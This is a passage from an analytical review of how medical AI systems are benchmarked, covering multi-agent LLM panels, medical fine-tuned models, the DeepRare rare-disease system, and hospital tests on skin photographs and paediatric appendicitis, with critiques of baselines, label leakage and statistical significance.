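| MedQA | Qwen-3 | 81 | 74–85 | 4 | 2 |
| PubMedQA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71 | 65–76 | 3 | 1 |
| PubMedQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 77–80 | 2 | 4 |
| PubMedQA | GPT-5.2 | 77 | 67–72 | 0 | 6 |
| PubMedQA | Qwen-3 | 76 | 62–80 | 3 | 2 |
| MedXpertQA | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33 | 30–41 | 2 | 3 |
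| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 66 | 69–73 | 6 | 0 |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.2 | 46 | 46–50 | 4 | 0 |
| MedXpertQA | Qwen-3 | 17 | 13–19 | 1 | 3 |
| PathVQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 78–83 | 0 | 5 |
| PathVQA | GLM-4.6V | 79 | 72–79 | 0 | 5 |
| PathVQA | GPT-5.2 | 76 | 73–77 | 2 | 3 |
| PathVQA | Qwen-3VL | 67 | 60–69 | 2 | 4 |
| VQA-RAD | Gemini 3 Flash | 69 | 72–79 | 6 | 0 |
| VQA-RAD | GLM-4.6V | 82 | 68–83 | 1 | 5 |
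| VQA-RAD | GPT-5.2 | 76 | 68–77 | 1 | 4 |
| VQA-RAD | Qwen-3VL | 61 | 65–70 | 6 | 0 |
| SLAKE | Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 90–97 | 2 | 3 |
| SLAKE | GLM-4.6V | 88 | 84–91 | 3 | 2 |
| SLAKE | GPT-5.2 | 92 | 90–94 | 2 | 3 |
| SLAKE | Qwen-3VL | 77 | 76–87 | 5 | 1 |

The multi-agent systems scored higher than the single model in 57 of the 144 comparisons, the same in 17 and lower in 70. On average they scored 0.4 points lower. HealthcareAgent, whose extra agents review ethics, emergencies and errors, averaged 3.5 points below the single model, which accounts for the overall deficit. The other five systems' averages ranged from 0.4 points below the single model to 0.6 points above it.

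Multi-agent systems improved least on single models that were already strong. Where the single model scored 90 percent or more, the multi-agent systems were worse in 20 of 30 comparisons and better in 6. Where it scored below 70 percent, they were better in 27 of 42. Discussion may well help more when the single model scores low, but chance would produce some of this pattern. All six comparisons in a table row use the same baseline score, so an unlucky baseline run makes every system in that row look good.

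Most of the individual differences are not statistically significant. The gap was 5 points or less in 113 of the 144 comparisons. With 100 questions per dataset, a 5-point gap is five questions, which cannot reach significance on McNemar's exact test even if the two systems disagree on no other questions.

The same results would look much better for multi-agent systems if a paper reported only the best of the six systems in each row. Multi-agent systems would then be ahead of the single model in 20 of 24 rows, with an average gain of 3 points.

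Zhu and colleagues then examined the agents' discussions, using Gemini 3 Flash to flag ten kinds of failure. It flagged agents for repeating their initial views without re-examining the evidence in 98.4 percent of cases. In 28.8 percent, it flagged the final decision for relying on an agent's title instead of the facts of the case. In one discussion of a pelvic scan, for example, two specialist agents stuck to one answer, but the system adopted another because it came from the agent labeled "Radiology". That agent ran on the same model as the others and had no extra training in radiology.

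The higher of these rates are probably overstated, since physicians confirmed only 152 of 200 flagged failures. Repetition is also harmless when the first answer is right. Still, the audit suggests that panels gain so little because copies of one model share the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement adds much less than a second physician's opinion would.

### Conventional methods

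MedAgentBoard adds conventional methods to the comparison. The table shows the best result in each group. The first three rows give accuracy and the others give AUROC, both in percent. AUROC is the chance that a program assigns a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50, and perfect ranking gives 100.

| Test | Conventional method | Single language model | Multi-agent system |
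|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions | 36.6 | 89.9 | 85.3 |
| PathVQA pathology images | 91.4 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| VQA-RAD scans | 89.1 | 69.6 | 77.1 |
| Death in hospital, MIMIC-IV records | 94.3 | 86.0 | 82.9 |
| Readmission within 30 days, MIMIC-IV records | 82.5 | 73.9 | 68.9 |
| Death from covid-19, Tongji Hospital records | 99.0 | 95.7 | 93.6 |

Language models did far better than conventional methods on text questions but worse on images and on predictions from patient records. Predicting death requires a program to interpret laboratory values over time, as many diagnoses do, although it is not itself diagnosis. Each test had only 200 questions or patients, so the small gaps are uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the gaps of 12 to 20 points on images.

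The conventional methods had trained on thousands of labeled cases from the same datasets, a large advantage over the language models, which saw at most two solved examples. A hospital with many labeled cases can use that advantage, but a rare disease may have too few cases to train a conventional method at all. Some conventional methods also did poorly. XGBoost, a widely used method that received data only from each patient's latest visit, scored 64.6 at predicting deaths in the MIMIC-IV records.

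On that test, the choice of language model mattered more than using a multi-agent system. DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.9 alone and 82.9 inside the multi-agent system ColaCare, while GPT-4o scored 86.0 alone.

### Reasoning models and agent frameworks

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through many steps before they answer, so a single model does some of what a panel does through discussion. Shao and colleagues tested whether panels still help these models. Their benchmark, MedicalAgentsBench, contains 862 questions from eight public datasets. They selected questions that fewer than half of the models they tried could answer, which lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MedQA from 88.2 to 32.2 percent.

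OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored 27.8 percent with a bare prompt. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 25.9 percent in the MedAgents panel and 24.2 percent in the MDAgents panel. Running o3-mini alone cost about a tenth as much as either panel, or less.

The highest score, 35.2 percent, came from o3-mini inside MDAgents. Shao and colleagues conclude that reasoning models and panels complement each other, because this score is 7 points higher than o3-mini's score alone. But o3-mini reached 33.0 percent with just a chain-of-thought prompt, so the panel added about 2 points beyond that. The table gives average accuracy in percent for all four models tested with panels.

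| Model | Chain-of-thought prompt | MedAgents | MDAgents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7 | 18.3 | 17.2 |
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 25.9 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 28.2 | 26.8 | 26.0 |
| o3-mini | 33.0 | 32.4 | 35.2 |

MedAgents did slightly worse than the prompt with every model, and MDAgents did worse with three of the four. Other methods did better, including AFlow, which automatically searches for a good sequence of steps and raised GPT-4o's score to 29.8 percent.

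The bare prompt was an especially weak baseline on the benchmark's MMLU-Pro questions, where o3-mini scored 15.0 percent with it and 40.3 percent with the chain-of-thought prompt. This subset, one of nine, accounts for more than half of the average gain from chain-of-thought prompting. The jump may reflect how the model answered under the bare prompt more than its medical reasoning.

The way the questions were selected could also inflate the gains. Models sometimes miss a question that they would get right on another attempt. A benchmark made of questions that models have missed will contain some of these, so any method that gives a model more attempts can appear to help. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that selecting questions by model failure is potentially circular. They ran the tests in early 2025, and today's models are much stronger.

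### Studies that report gains

The strongest evidence for panels comes from developers who ran their own system and competing ones on the same model. You and colleagues (March 2026) compared their system with five kinds of prompt and three earlier multi-agent systems, using seven underlying models and repeating each test three times. Their system had the highest average accuracy with every model, which is hard to attribute to luck.

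The size of the gain varied widely. With Llama, the system scored 13.2 points higher than a chain-of-thought prompt, but with m1, a small medical model, the gain was only 2.2 points. With DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, the system scored 4.1 points higher than the next best method, or about six cases across the three datasets. The average also includes a loss on ER-Reason, where the small model medgemma scored 22.5 percent inside the system and 26.7 percent with a chain-of-thought prompt that included solved examples.

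Some of these gains may come from extra computation. The self-consistency baseline took a vote over three answers, while the multi-agent system ran the model many more times for each case. A vote over more answers, using as much computation as the multi-agent system, would have been a stronger test.

Discussion changed fewer answers with the stronger model. DeepSeek-R1's specialists changed their diagnosis in only 7.3 percent of the abdominal cases and 8.1 percent of the published cases, which is consistent with the small gains MedAgentAudit found for strong models. The panel may still produce better explanations. Two physicians compared 12 pairs of written explanations and preferred the panel's in 66.7 percent of their judgments, but they also found factual errors in 37.5 percent of their reviews of the panel's explanations.

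TeamMedAgents, a system built by Mishra and colleagues, improves on other systems mainly by using fewer tokens. Its agents review one another's reasoning, and a weighted vote decides the answer. With Gemma-3-4B, it practically tied with ReConcile on the five datasets both systems ran on, scoring 51.9 percent to ReConcile's 51.6 percent. Its overall average was lower, at 49.4 percent, but that figure includes three datasets on which ReConcile was not run. TeamMedAgents used about half as many tokens as ReConcile and less than a seventh as many as MDAgents.

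Single agents scored 10 to 25 points lower than TeamMedAgents on this model, but they used far fewer tokens, so a vote among three to seven single-agent answers would be a fairer baseline. Using a better model made a larger difference than any panel design. With GPT-4o, TeamMedAgents averaged 77.6 percent.

### Medical models and the general models behind them

The natural baseline for a fine-tuned medical model is the general model its developers started from. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for seven medical language models and two medical vision-language models in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, so that a prompt designed for the medical model could not put the general one at a disadvantage.

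Most of the medical language models did not consistently improve on their general counterparts. When the prompt included three solved examples, the medical models were significantly better in 12.1 percent of comparisons, significantly worse in 38.2 percent, and statistically tied in the rest. These models are now old, and the result does not rule out that medical training can work.

Results were more favorable for a later pair of models. Google built MedGemma-4B from Gemma-3-4B, and Mishra and colleagues ran both inside TeamMedAgents. The medical model averaged 58.9 percent, 9.4 points more than the general one, and did better on seven of eight datasets. The gain was 16.6 points on MedQA but only 4.9 on DDXPlus, which tests differential diagnosis with simulated patients. On PMC-VQA, a set of image questions, the medical model scored 4.7 points lower. Medical training may therefore help more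 with exam questions than with diagnosis, though one pair of small models is too little evidence to be sure.

MedAgentBoard reports mixed results on patient records for HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model built from Qwen2.5-7B. The medical model predicted deaths better than Qwen2.5-7B in the two hospital datasets, with AUROC scores of 70 against 62 and 85 against 80. It was worse at predicting readmission, scoring 51 against 56, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. Each test used only 200 patients, so none of these differences is reliable.

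Medical models can also fall behind newer general models. Of the five small models that You and colleagues tested in their system, the general model Qwen3-8B had the highest average, at 40.2 percent. Three of the other four were medical models, including m1, whose developers had started from an older Qwen model. A hospital considering a medical model needs to compare it with the best general model the hospital can run now, as well as with the model it was built from.

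In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (late 2025), Vishwanath and colleagues compared two commercial assistants for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 1,000 items from MedQA and HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. The general models did better than the clinical assistants, and GPT-5 scored highest.

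OpenAI developed both GPT-5 and HealthBench, which may have helped its model on that part of the test. The items also did not measure how well a product finds and cites medical sources, a central function of both assistants. The researchers compared finished products without testing the assistants' underlying models as baselines, so it is unclear whether the medical additions improved those models or made them worse.

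## Developers' tests on their own hospitals' cases

Records from developers' own hospitals are closer to clinical practice than published cases, because clinicians wrote the notes while treating patients. But the people who built the system often also choose the cases and decide on the correct answers.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested DeepRare, their multi-agent system for diagnosing rare diseases, on public datasets and on patients of Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, where several of them work. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (2025) describes how they built and tested it. *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

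### Assembling a hospital dataset

Zhao and colleagues started with 352,425 outpatient and emergency records from 42,248 patients. They used an LLM to find the patients with a rare disease, which excluded 28,150 people. They then removed another 8,278 whose notes did not yield usable symptoms. That left 5,820 patients, about 14 percent of the original group. The 975 most recent became the test set. The other 4,845 went into a library of solved cases that DeepRare searches when it diagnoses a new patient.

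These exclusions probably make the test easier than diagnosing patients in a clinic. As with published cases, the test leaves out patients who never received a diagnosis, and requiring usable symptoms favors patients with clear notes.

Everyone in the test set has a rare disease, so the test cannot measure how often the system wrongly flags people who don't have one. Zhao and colleagues later added a screening component and tried it on 1,227 patients with rare diseases and 4,825 people who were healthy or had common ones. Of the people it flagged as having a rare disease, 84 percent did. The published figures imply a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 96 percent. At those rates, only about 30 percent of its flags would be right in a clinic where 2 percent of patients had a rare disease.

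The diagnoses used as correct answers can also be wrong when authors assign them by reading the records, especially if they have already seen the system's answers. The Xinhua cases have a stronger reference standard because, according to the first preprint, genetic testing validated the diagnoses.

The Xinhua test is internal, like HeartAgent's MIMIC test, because the test patients and the library patients attended the same hospital. Zhao and colleagues merged each person's repeat visits, but relatives with the same inherited disease could still be in both groups.

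A model's accuracy at one hospital can be a poor guide to its accuracy at another. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, RaDaR, at four hospitals in China and Singapore. Its top-5 accuracy ranged from 48 to 84 percent.

Some self-collected sets are also very small. In *A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested their system, Hygieia, on several public datasets and on five patients from Yale. Each Yale patient accounts for 20 percentage points of the accuracy on that set. Outside researchers cannot directly obtain the Yale cases. The DeepRare team has been more open. It released its code, and researchers can apply for the hospital data with a study proposal and ethics approval.

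### Label leakage

Hospital records are prone to label leakage because clinicians keep adding to them after making the diagnosis. A discharge summary often names the disease. Deleting the name may not be enough, since a drug, a referral or an unusual blood test can reveal what the physicians suspected.

Several of the example cases that Zhao and colleagues published have this problem. One patient's list of findings includes "renal tubular acidosis", and the correct diagnosis is a subtype of renal tubular acidosis. The list for a newborn with an enzyme deficiency includes "neonatal death", which nobody could have known while a diagnosis might still have helped the child. A third patient's list includes focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a form of kidney scarring that is also the correct diagnosis. DeepRare suggested five other diseases, so leakage does not guarantee a correct diagnosis. These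 examples do not show how common leakage was in the full datasets.

Researchers can reduce leakage by giving the system only what clinicians had written by a certain date, so that later notes cannot reveal the diagnosis. Chen and colleagues did this for 113 patients at two Beijing hospitals, adding the record of one visit at a time. In 61 percent of cases, RaDaR's list of up to ten diseases included the final diagnosis before the physicians first recorded suspecting it. In another 26 percent it did so at the same visit, and in 13 percent it missed the diagnosis. The physicians may have suspected some diseases before writing them down, and they were not asked to list ten possibilities.

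### Cases that models have not seen

Hospital records make good test cases mainly because models are unlikely to have trained on them, and this advantage is even greater when the system being tested searches the internet. DeepRare uses general search engines and PubMed while it works, and many of its public test cases come from published papers. Zhao and colleagues removed identical cases from DeepRare's library, but a web search might still return the article that a test case came from. A search is much less likely to find an unpublished case from Xinhua.

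As in the HeartAgent study, though, privacy meant that the researchers could compare their system only with models they could run themselves. DeepRare's first suggestion was right in 58.3 percent of the 975 cases. The best of these other models, a medical model called Baichuan-14B, scored 43.4 percent, and DeepSeek-V3, the general model inside DeepRare, scored 42.4 percent alone. DeepRare's 16-point gain over DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that the rest of the system helped at this hospital.

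### How DeepRare works

DeepRare accepts a written description of a patient, a list of symptoms or both, and can also use genetic data. It converts the description into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 bodily abnormalities. It then searches websites, medical literature and its library of 67,795 solved cases. It also runs two conventional programs, PhenoBrain and PubCaseFinder, that list possible diseases based on HPO terms.

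A central LLM uses this material to draft a provisional list of diseases. If genetic data are available, the program Exomiser ranks the patient's gene variants and the LLM revises the list. The system then searches for information on each proposed disease, and the LLM checks whether the disease fits the patient. If none fits, the process starts again with a broader search. Otherwise, DeepRare returns five ranked diagnoses with references.

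In a review of 180 cases, physicians judged 95.4 percent of these references accurate. This figure does not measure diagnostic accuracy, because a system can cite reliable sources for a wrong diagnosis.

### The average of 57 percent

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), the version in *Nature*, tests DeepRare on seven public datasets and two from hospitals. The abstract gives an average top-1 accuracy (Recall@1) of 57.18 percent with HPO terms as input and a lead of 23.79 percentage points (written as "23.79%") over the next best method. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of DeepRare and the best baseline on each public dataset.

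| Dataset | Cases | DeepRare | Best baseline | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 40 | 70.0 | DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval, 42.5 | 27.5 |
| HMS | 88 | 57.0 | GPT-4o, 47.7 | 9.2 |
| LIRICAL | 370 | 56.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning, 38.1 | 17.8 |
| RAMEDIS | 624 | 72.6 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 42.5 | 30.1 |
| MyGene2 | 146 | 72.6 | PhenoBrain, 45.2 | 27.4 |
| DDD | 2,283 | 43.0 | DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval, 39.4 | 3.6 |
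| MIMIC-IV-Rare | 1,875 | 29.2 | DeepSeek-R1 with web search, 20.0 | 9.2 |

The 57.18 percent is a plain average of the seven scores, so the 40 MME cases count as much as the 2,283 DDD cases. If every case counts equally, DeepRare's accuracy is 43.7 percent and the best baseline, DeepSeek-R1, reaches 29.0 percent, so the lead shrinks to about 15 points. Both averages are valid, but DeepRare's advantage was smaller on the two largest sets, which contain three quarters of the cases.

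The next best method in the abstract is Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode, which averaged 33.39 percent. It received only a prompt, without the web searches, conventional programs or solved cases available to DeepRare. DeepSeek-V3, DeepRare's underlying model, scored lower than Claude when used alone, at 27.1 percent, so the comparison with Claude did not exaggerate the benefit of DeepRare's design by setting it against a weaker model.

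The wording of the baseline prompt may have mattered too. The prompt called for a "diverse and comprehensive" list and mentioned five diagnoses in one line and ten in another. Unlike DeepRare's own instructions, it had no instruction to put the most likely disease first, which could have lowered the baselines' top-1 scores in particular.

DeepRare's top-5 accuracy, which counts a correct diagnosis anywhere in the first five, was 67.5 percent. That was 14 points higher than the next best method, PhenoBrain, which scored 53.1 percent and is one of the programs DeepRare consults. On DDD, however, PhenoBrain had the higher top-5 accuracy, with 63.1 percent to DeepRare's 56.7.

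The headline figure also comes from the best of five versions of DeepRare, each with a different central model. The other four averaged between 50.4 and 55.6 percent, so picking the best version can explain only a small part of the lead.

The first preprint also reports "100% accuracy for 1013 diseases". Its tests of DeepRare covered 6,401 cases of 2,919 diseases, about two per disease, so many of the 1,013 probably had only one case. For one correct answer out of one, the 95 percent Wilson interval for accuracy is 21 to 100 percent.

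### How much the solved cases contribute

Zhao and colleagues tested parts of DeepRare separately, and the results help explain its large leads on some public datasets. The first four rows of the table use GPT-4o as the central model. The last row uses DeepSeek-V3 on about 150 Xinhua patients whose diseases did not appear in the library. All figures are top-1 accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Model alone | Model and library | DeepRare without library | Full DeepRare |
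|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 2.5 | 62.5 | 42.5 | 72.5 |
| HMS | 47.7 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| LIRICAL | 31.1 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 51.6 |
| RAMEDIS | 35.5 | 70.0 | 36.9 | 73.2 |
| Xinhua, diseases not in library | 26.1 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 37.3 |

On RAMEDIS, a collection of metabolic disease cases, adding only the library of solved cases doubled GPT-4o's accuracy, while adding the rest of DeepRare without the library raised it by about one point. Zhao and colleagues explain that the library contains cases very similar to those in RAMEDIS and MME. Across the first four datasets, GPT-4o averaged 29 percent alone, 55 percent with the library and 63 percent as part of the full system. Most of the gain came from access to solved cases, which the baselines could also have had.

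Searching old cases is a legitimate way to diagnose patients and could help a hospital with a large archive, but diseases that are new to the archive are a harder test. On the Xinhua patients with such diseases, the full system still beat DeepSeek-V3 by 11 percentage points, or 17 patients. This is better evidence for the design as a whole than the larger gains on MME and RAMEDIS, although overall accuracy was only 37 percent.

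### The comparison with Exomiser

Exomiser is a program that uses a patient's symptoms and genetic sequencing data to rank the gene variants most likely to cause the disease. It is a demanding baseline for DeepRare because clinicians already use it. It is also a component of DeepRare, so the comparison measures what the rest of the system adds. The table gives top-1 accuracy with 95 percent Wilson intervals.

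| Test | Cases | DeepRare | Exomiser | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, first preprint | 109 | 70.6% (62–78) | 53.2% (44–62) | 17.4 |
| Xinhua, *Nature* version | 168 | 69.1% (62–76) | 55.9% (48–63) | 13.2 |
| Hunan Children's Hospital | 162 | 63.6% (56–71) | 58.0% (50–65) | 5.6 |

The percentages imply that DeepRare was right in 22 more cases than Exomiser at Xinhua and 9 more at Hunan. The Xinhua lead is statistically significant unless the two programs disagreed on more than about two thirds of the cases, which is very unlikely. The Hunan lead is significant only if they disagreed on 17 cases or fewer. They disagreed on at least 22 at Xinhua, so the Hunan lead is probably not significant.

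If the programs disagreed on a quarter of the cases at each hospital, the approximate 95 percent interval for DeepRare's lead would run from 6 to 20 points at Xinhua, and from 2 points behind to 13 points ahead at Hunan. These intervals overlap widely, so the smaller lead at Hunan does not prove that DeepRare works less well away from its developers' hospital. The difference could be due to chance or to the library, which includes thousands of Xinhua patients. For both hospitals combined, the lead is about 9 points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 15.

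Comparing the two versions of the paper also suggests a smaller lead than the 17 points first reported. If the first 109 Xinhua patients are among the later 168 and their results did not change, DeepRare was right in 39 of the 59 added cases and Exomiser in 36. That is a lead of only 5 points, close to the lead at Hunan. With so few patients this is weak evidence, but 5 to 10 points is a more cautious expectation for a new hospital than 17.

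The scoring may also have favored DeepRare. Exomiser mainly ranks genes and variants, and one gene can cause several diseases. In one of the paper's examples, the correct diagnosis is Coffin–Siris syndrome 4, a developmental disorder, and both systems' top five suggestions involve the same genes in the same order. For the third gene, Exomiser named a tumor syndrome and DeepRare named the correct disease. DeepRare's answer was more useful, but a geneticist who looked up Exomiser's third gene would have found the same disease. In another example, DeepRare ranked the correct eye disease first and Exomiser's top five did not include it, so differences in naming don't explain the whole gain.

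Exomiser may not be the strongest conventional baseline either. *RareCollab* (2026), which introduces another LLM system, reports gains of 20 to 27 percent over Exomiser but only 9 to 11 percent over AI-MARRVEL, another program that ranks variants.

### Exomiser without genetic data

Exomiser can also work from symptoms alone, but Zhao and colleagues left it out of the comparison on the seven public datasets. In a benchmark cited by *GraphRareBench* (2026), Reese and colleagues compared general LLMs with Exomiser running on symptoms alone, and concluded that the LLMs had not reached the diagnostic accuracy of traditional rare-disease tools. The "next best method" in the DeepRare study may therefore be weaker than Exomiser, which was already available.

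It is uncertain how much this omission matters. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) also ran Exomiser on symptoms alone, which ranked the correct gene first in 21 percent of cases of less rare diseases and 13 percent of ultra-rare ones. These figures are for genes and come from different cases, so they cannot be compared directly with DeepRare's average of 57 percent, but they suggest that Exomiser would not have come close to it without genetic data.

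Newer language models may also outperform conventional programs. Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on the 5,213 cases used by Reese and colleagues. It reached a top-5 accuracy of 48.2 percent, higher than that of every conventional program they tried, including Exomiser. This does not contradict the earlier finding about general models, because RaDaR's developers had trained it specifically on rare diseases.

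### The comparison with five physicians

Zhao and colleagues also compared DeepRare with five rare-disease specialists with more than ten years of experience. DeepRare and the physicians worked from unprocessed outpatient notes, and the physicians could use a search engine. DeepRare identified more of the diseases.

Using original notes makes this test more realistic than one based on tidy lists of symptoms. But the physicians could not question or examine the patients or order tests, which is much of how specialists reach a diagnosis. There were also only five physicians, too few to conclude much about rare-disease specialists in general.

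### Tests by developers of rival systems

The available outside tests of DeepRare come from people who built competing systems. They benefit if it scores low, and they may run it less well than its own developers would.

Chen and colleagues ran DeepRare at three Chinese hospitals but could not replicate two of its components. RaDaR's top-5 accuracy was 35, 35 and 21 percentage points higher than DeepRare's, but RaDaR used the full clinical notes, while DeepRare used extracted symptoms. Chen and colleagues also tested RaDaR on symptoms alone, which allows a fairer comparison. The table gives top-5 accuracy in percent, with DeepRare's scores calculated from the published gaps.

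| Hospital | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, symptoms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 66.9 | 35.1 | 32.2 |
| Xuanwu | 72.6 | 28.6 | 37.1 |
| Xijing | 84.1 | 55.6 | 63.0 |

With similar input, DeepRare was slightly behind at one hospital and ahead at the other two. The large gaps therefore come mainly from differences in input. Chen and colleagues attribute them partly to errors in extracting symptoms and to details lost in the process. Leakage is another possible explanation, because full notes can contain clues to the diagnosis that a list of symptoms leaves out.

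DeepRare's accuracy at these hospitals was also well below the 74 percent top-5 accuracy Zhao and colleagues report for Xinhua. Different patients, missing components and the lack of a local case library could all contribute, so the drop cannot be attributed to any one of them.

*DeepBD* (2026), a paper on genetic birth defects, gave DeepRare a list of candidate variants from Exomiser to rerank. DeepRare ranked the correct variant first in 48.9 percent of cases, compared with 49.0 percent for Exomiser, and their top-3, top-5 and top-10 scores were identical. DeepRare did not improve the ranking, but its developers had designed it to name diseases, and the paper warns against treating the result as a test of diagnosis.

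Liu and colleagues give examples of DeepRare making a wrong diagnosis and giving different answers when the same case is run again. These examples show that such failures happen, but not how often.

### Other systems tested on public and hospital cases

Accuracy gains on public cases can shrink sharply on hospital patients. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) built liteOdyssey, a written diagnostic procedure that a general LLM follows using medical databases. It raised top-1 accuracy from 26.5 to 59.3 percent on 1,243 public cases. On 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US program for people whom earlier doctors could not diagnose, accuracy rose from 16.7 to 20.4 percent. The gain fell from 33 points to 4, even though the developers had adapted the procedure using 50 of the network's patients.

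The hospital result is still useful. The gain was statistically significant and almost the same on the 465 patients not used for the adaptation. Physicians who did not know which system produced each answer also rated liteOdyssey's answers higher. These patients' cases are unusually difficult, so the benefit could be larger in an ordinary genetics clinic.

Several of DeepRare's developers also worked on Deep-DxSearch, the reward-trained search system from *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*. They tested it on public and hospital data and compared its training with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked answers. The fine-tuned models often did worse on unfamiliar cohorts. One likely reason is that they also learn which diseases are common in their training data and how its notes are written. That knowledge would raise scores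 on patients from the same source, so developers need cases from elsewhere to discover that it does not transfer.

The 160 hospital cases used to test DxDirector-7B are a useful addition to its public tests, because the exam questions in those tests shared a source with its training material. The model started with only a complaint, without many of the clues in a complete record. But GPT-4o, playing the physician, could answer the model's requests only from that record, which contained only the tests the hospital's physicians had ordered. If the model requested a different test, the record contained no real result for it. With 160 cases, the margin of error is as much as 8 points in either direction, which is too wide to confirm a lead of a few points over another system.

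## Independent tests on hospital records

Researchers who test someone else's system have little reason to pick cases that suit it. Routine hospital records also contain problems that published cases mostly lack. A referring doctor may leave out an important symptom or suggest the wrong disease, and a useful result may be missing because nobody ordered the test. The mix of diseases differs from that in public datasets. The reference diagnosis often comes from a clinical note or a billing code, which hospital staff recorded to treat the patient or to get paid.

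### Skin photographs at Yale

*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?*, a study by Yale researchers, tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and four open models on three public image sets and then on 5,811 hospital consultations with 46,405 photographs. Each model suggested three diagnoses, and an LLM judge checked a random sample from each dataset to see whether the correct diagnosis was among the three. The table shows top-3 accuracy, in percent, for GPT-4.1 and MedGemma-4B, the best of the four open models.

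| Test | GPT-4.1 | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| DermNet (public) | 42.25 | 26.55 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (public) | 32.35 | 20.00 |
| SCIN (public) | 48.60 | 39.50 |
| Yale, photographs only | 24.65 | 13.35 |
| Yale, photographs and referral notes | 38.93 | 28.75 |

Both models did worse at Yale than on any public set when given only photographs, but scored within the range of their public results when also given the referring clinician's note. The scores without notes show how much harder the hospital photographs were, but they understate how accurate the models would be in practice, because dermatologists normally receive a note with such photographs.

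Notes that only described the patient raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.5 to 32.2 percent, while notes that also suggested a diagnosis raised it from 23.1 to 46.6 percent. Since the model was about equally accurate on the photographs alone in both groups, the larger gain probably came from the suggestions. A model can score well on this test by repeating a referring clinician's correct guess, so the clinicians' own accuracy would be a useful baseline.

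Notes could also lead the models to wrong diagnoses. The paper reports that adding a note worsened SkinGPT-4's results in up to 84 percent of cases, but this percentage covers only cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from the photographs. The published figures imply that there were only 19 such cases and that the model got 16 of them wrong after a note was added. With descriptive notes, GPT-4.1 changed from a right answer to a wrong one in about 8 percent of all cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in about 16 percent. Some of these answers might also have changed if the model had answered twice without a note.

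Disease severity is one of several possible causes of the drop on photographs alone, but it cannot explain the whole drop. Severe diseases made up 44 percent of the Yale cases and about 19 percent of the public ones, and most models did worse on severe cases. Even if GPT-4.1 had missed every severe case on DermNet, raising their share from 19 to 44 percent would have lowered its accuracy there only from 42 to about 29 percent, still above its 25 percent at Yale. MedGemma's accuracy also fell, though it did about as well on severe cases as on others.

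The hospital photographs also varied in lighting and framing, and many showed several patches of affected skin or a distracting background. Drug rashes were more common than in the public sets. The models may have seen some of the public images during training, which would have raised their public scores. The reference standard at Yale was the consulting dermatologist's list of possible diagnoses, and examining a patient can reveal things that no photograph shows. These conditions all changed together, so the study cannot show how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of photo quality, for example, researchers would need good and poor photographs of the same patients.

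Errors by the LLM judge are a less likely cause. The researchers compared its decisions with those of dermatologists using the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted answers that were correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepted. The judge scored 0.87 to 0.88 out of 1 across public and hospital cases.

The dermatologists also rated how specifically each model described the skin. On the hospital cases, MedGemma's descriptions averaged more than 4 out of 5 when its diagnosis was right and just over 1 when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that the models failed mainly because they missed relevant features, not because they reasoned poorly about them. But a model that has identified the right disease can describe its typical appearance from memory, so the correct diagnosis may have led to the specific description rather than the reverse.

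All five models are now out of date. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the open models are small, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Current models would probably score higher on both public and hospital images, but these results cannot show whether the gap between the two scores has narrowed.

### Children with suspected appendicitis

*Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) compares six language models with ClaMPAPP, a hybrid system that Bateni and Abdolali built. Its small language model extracts facts from a note, such as the child's temperature, blood counts and the width of the appendix on ultrasound. XGBoost, the conventional method mentioned earlier, then calculates the risk of appendicitis from those facts. Bateni and Abdolali trained XGBoost on 580 children from a hospital in Regensburg, Germany. They tested the system on 202 other children from Regensburg and, as external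 validation, on 301 from Düsseldorf. Other researchers had collected both datasets.

In Düsseldorf, 230 children had appendicitis and 71 did not. The table compares the hybrid and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a rule that diagnoses appendicitis in every child.

| Result in Düsseldorf | Hybrid | GPT-5.5 | Always "appendicitis" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 15 | 78 | 0 |
| False alarms | 43 | 10 | 71 |
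| Sensitivity | 93.5% | 66.1% | 100% |
| Specificity | 39.4% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 80.7% | 70.8% | 76.4% |
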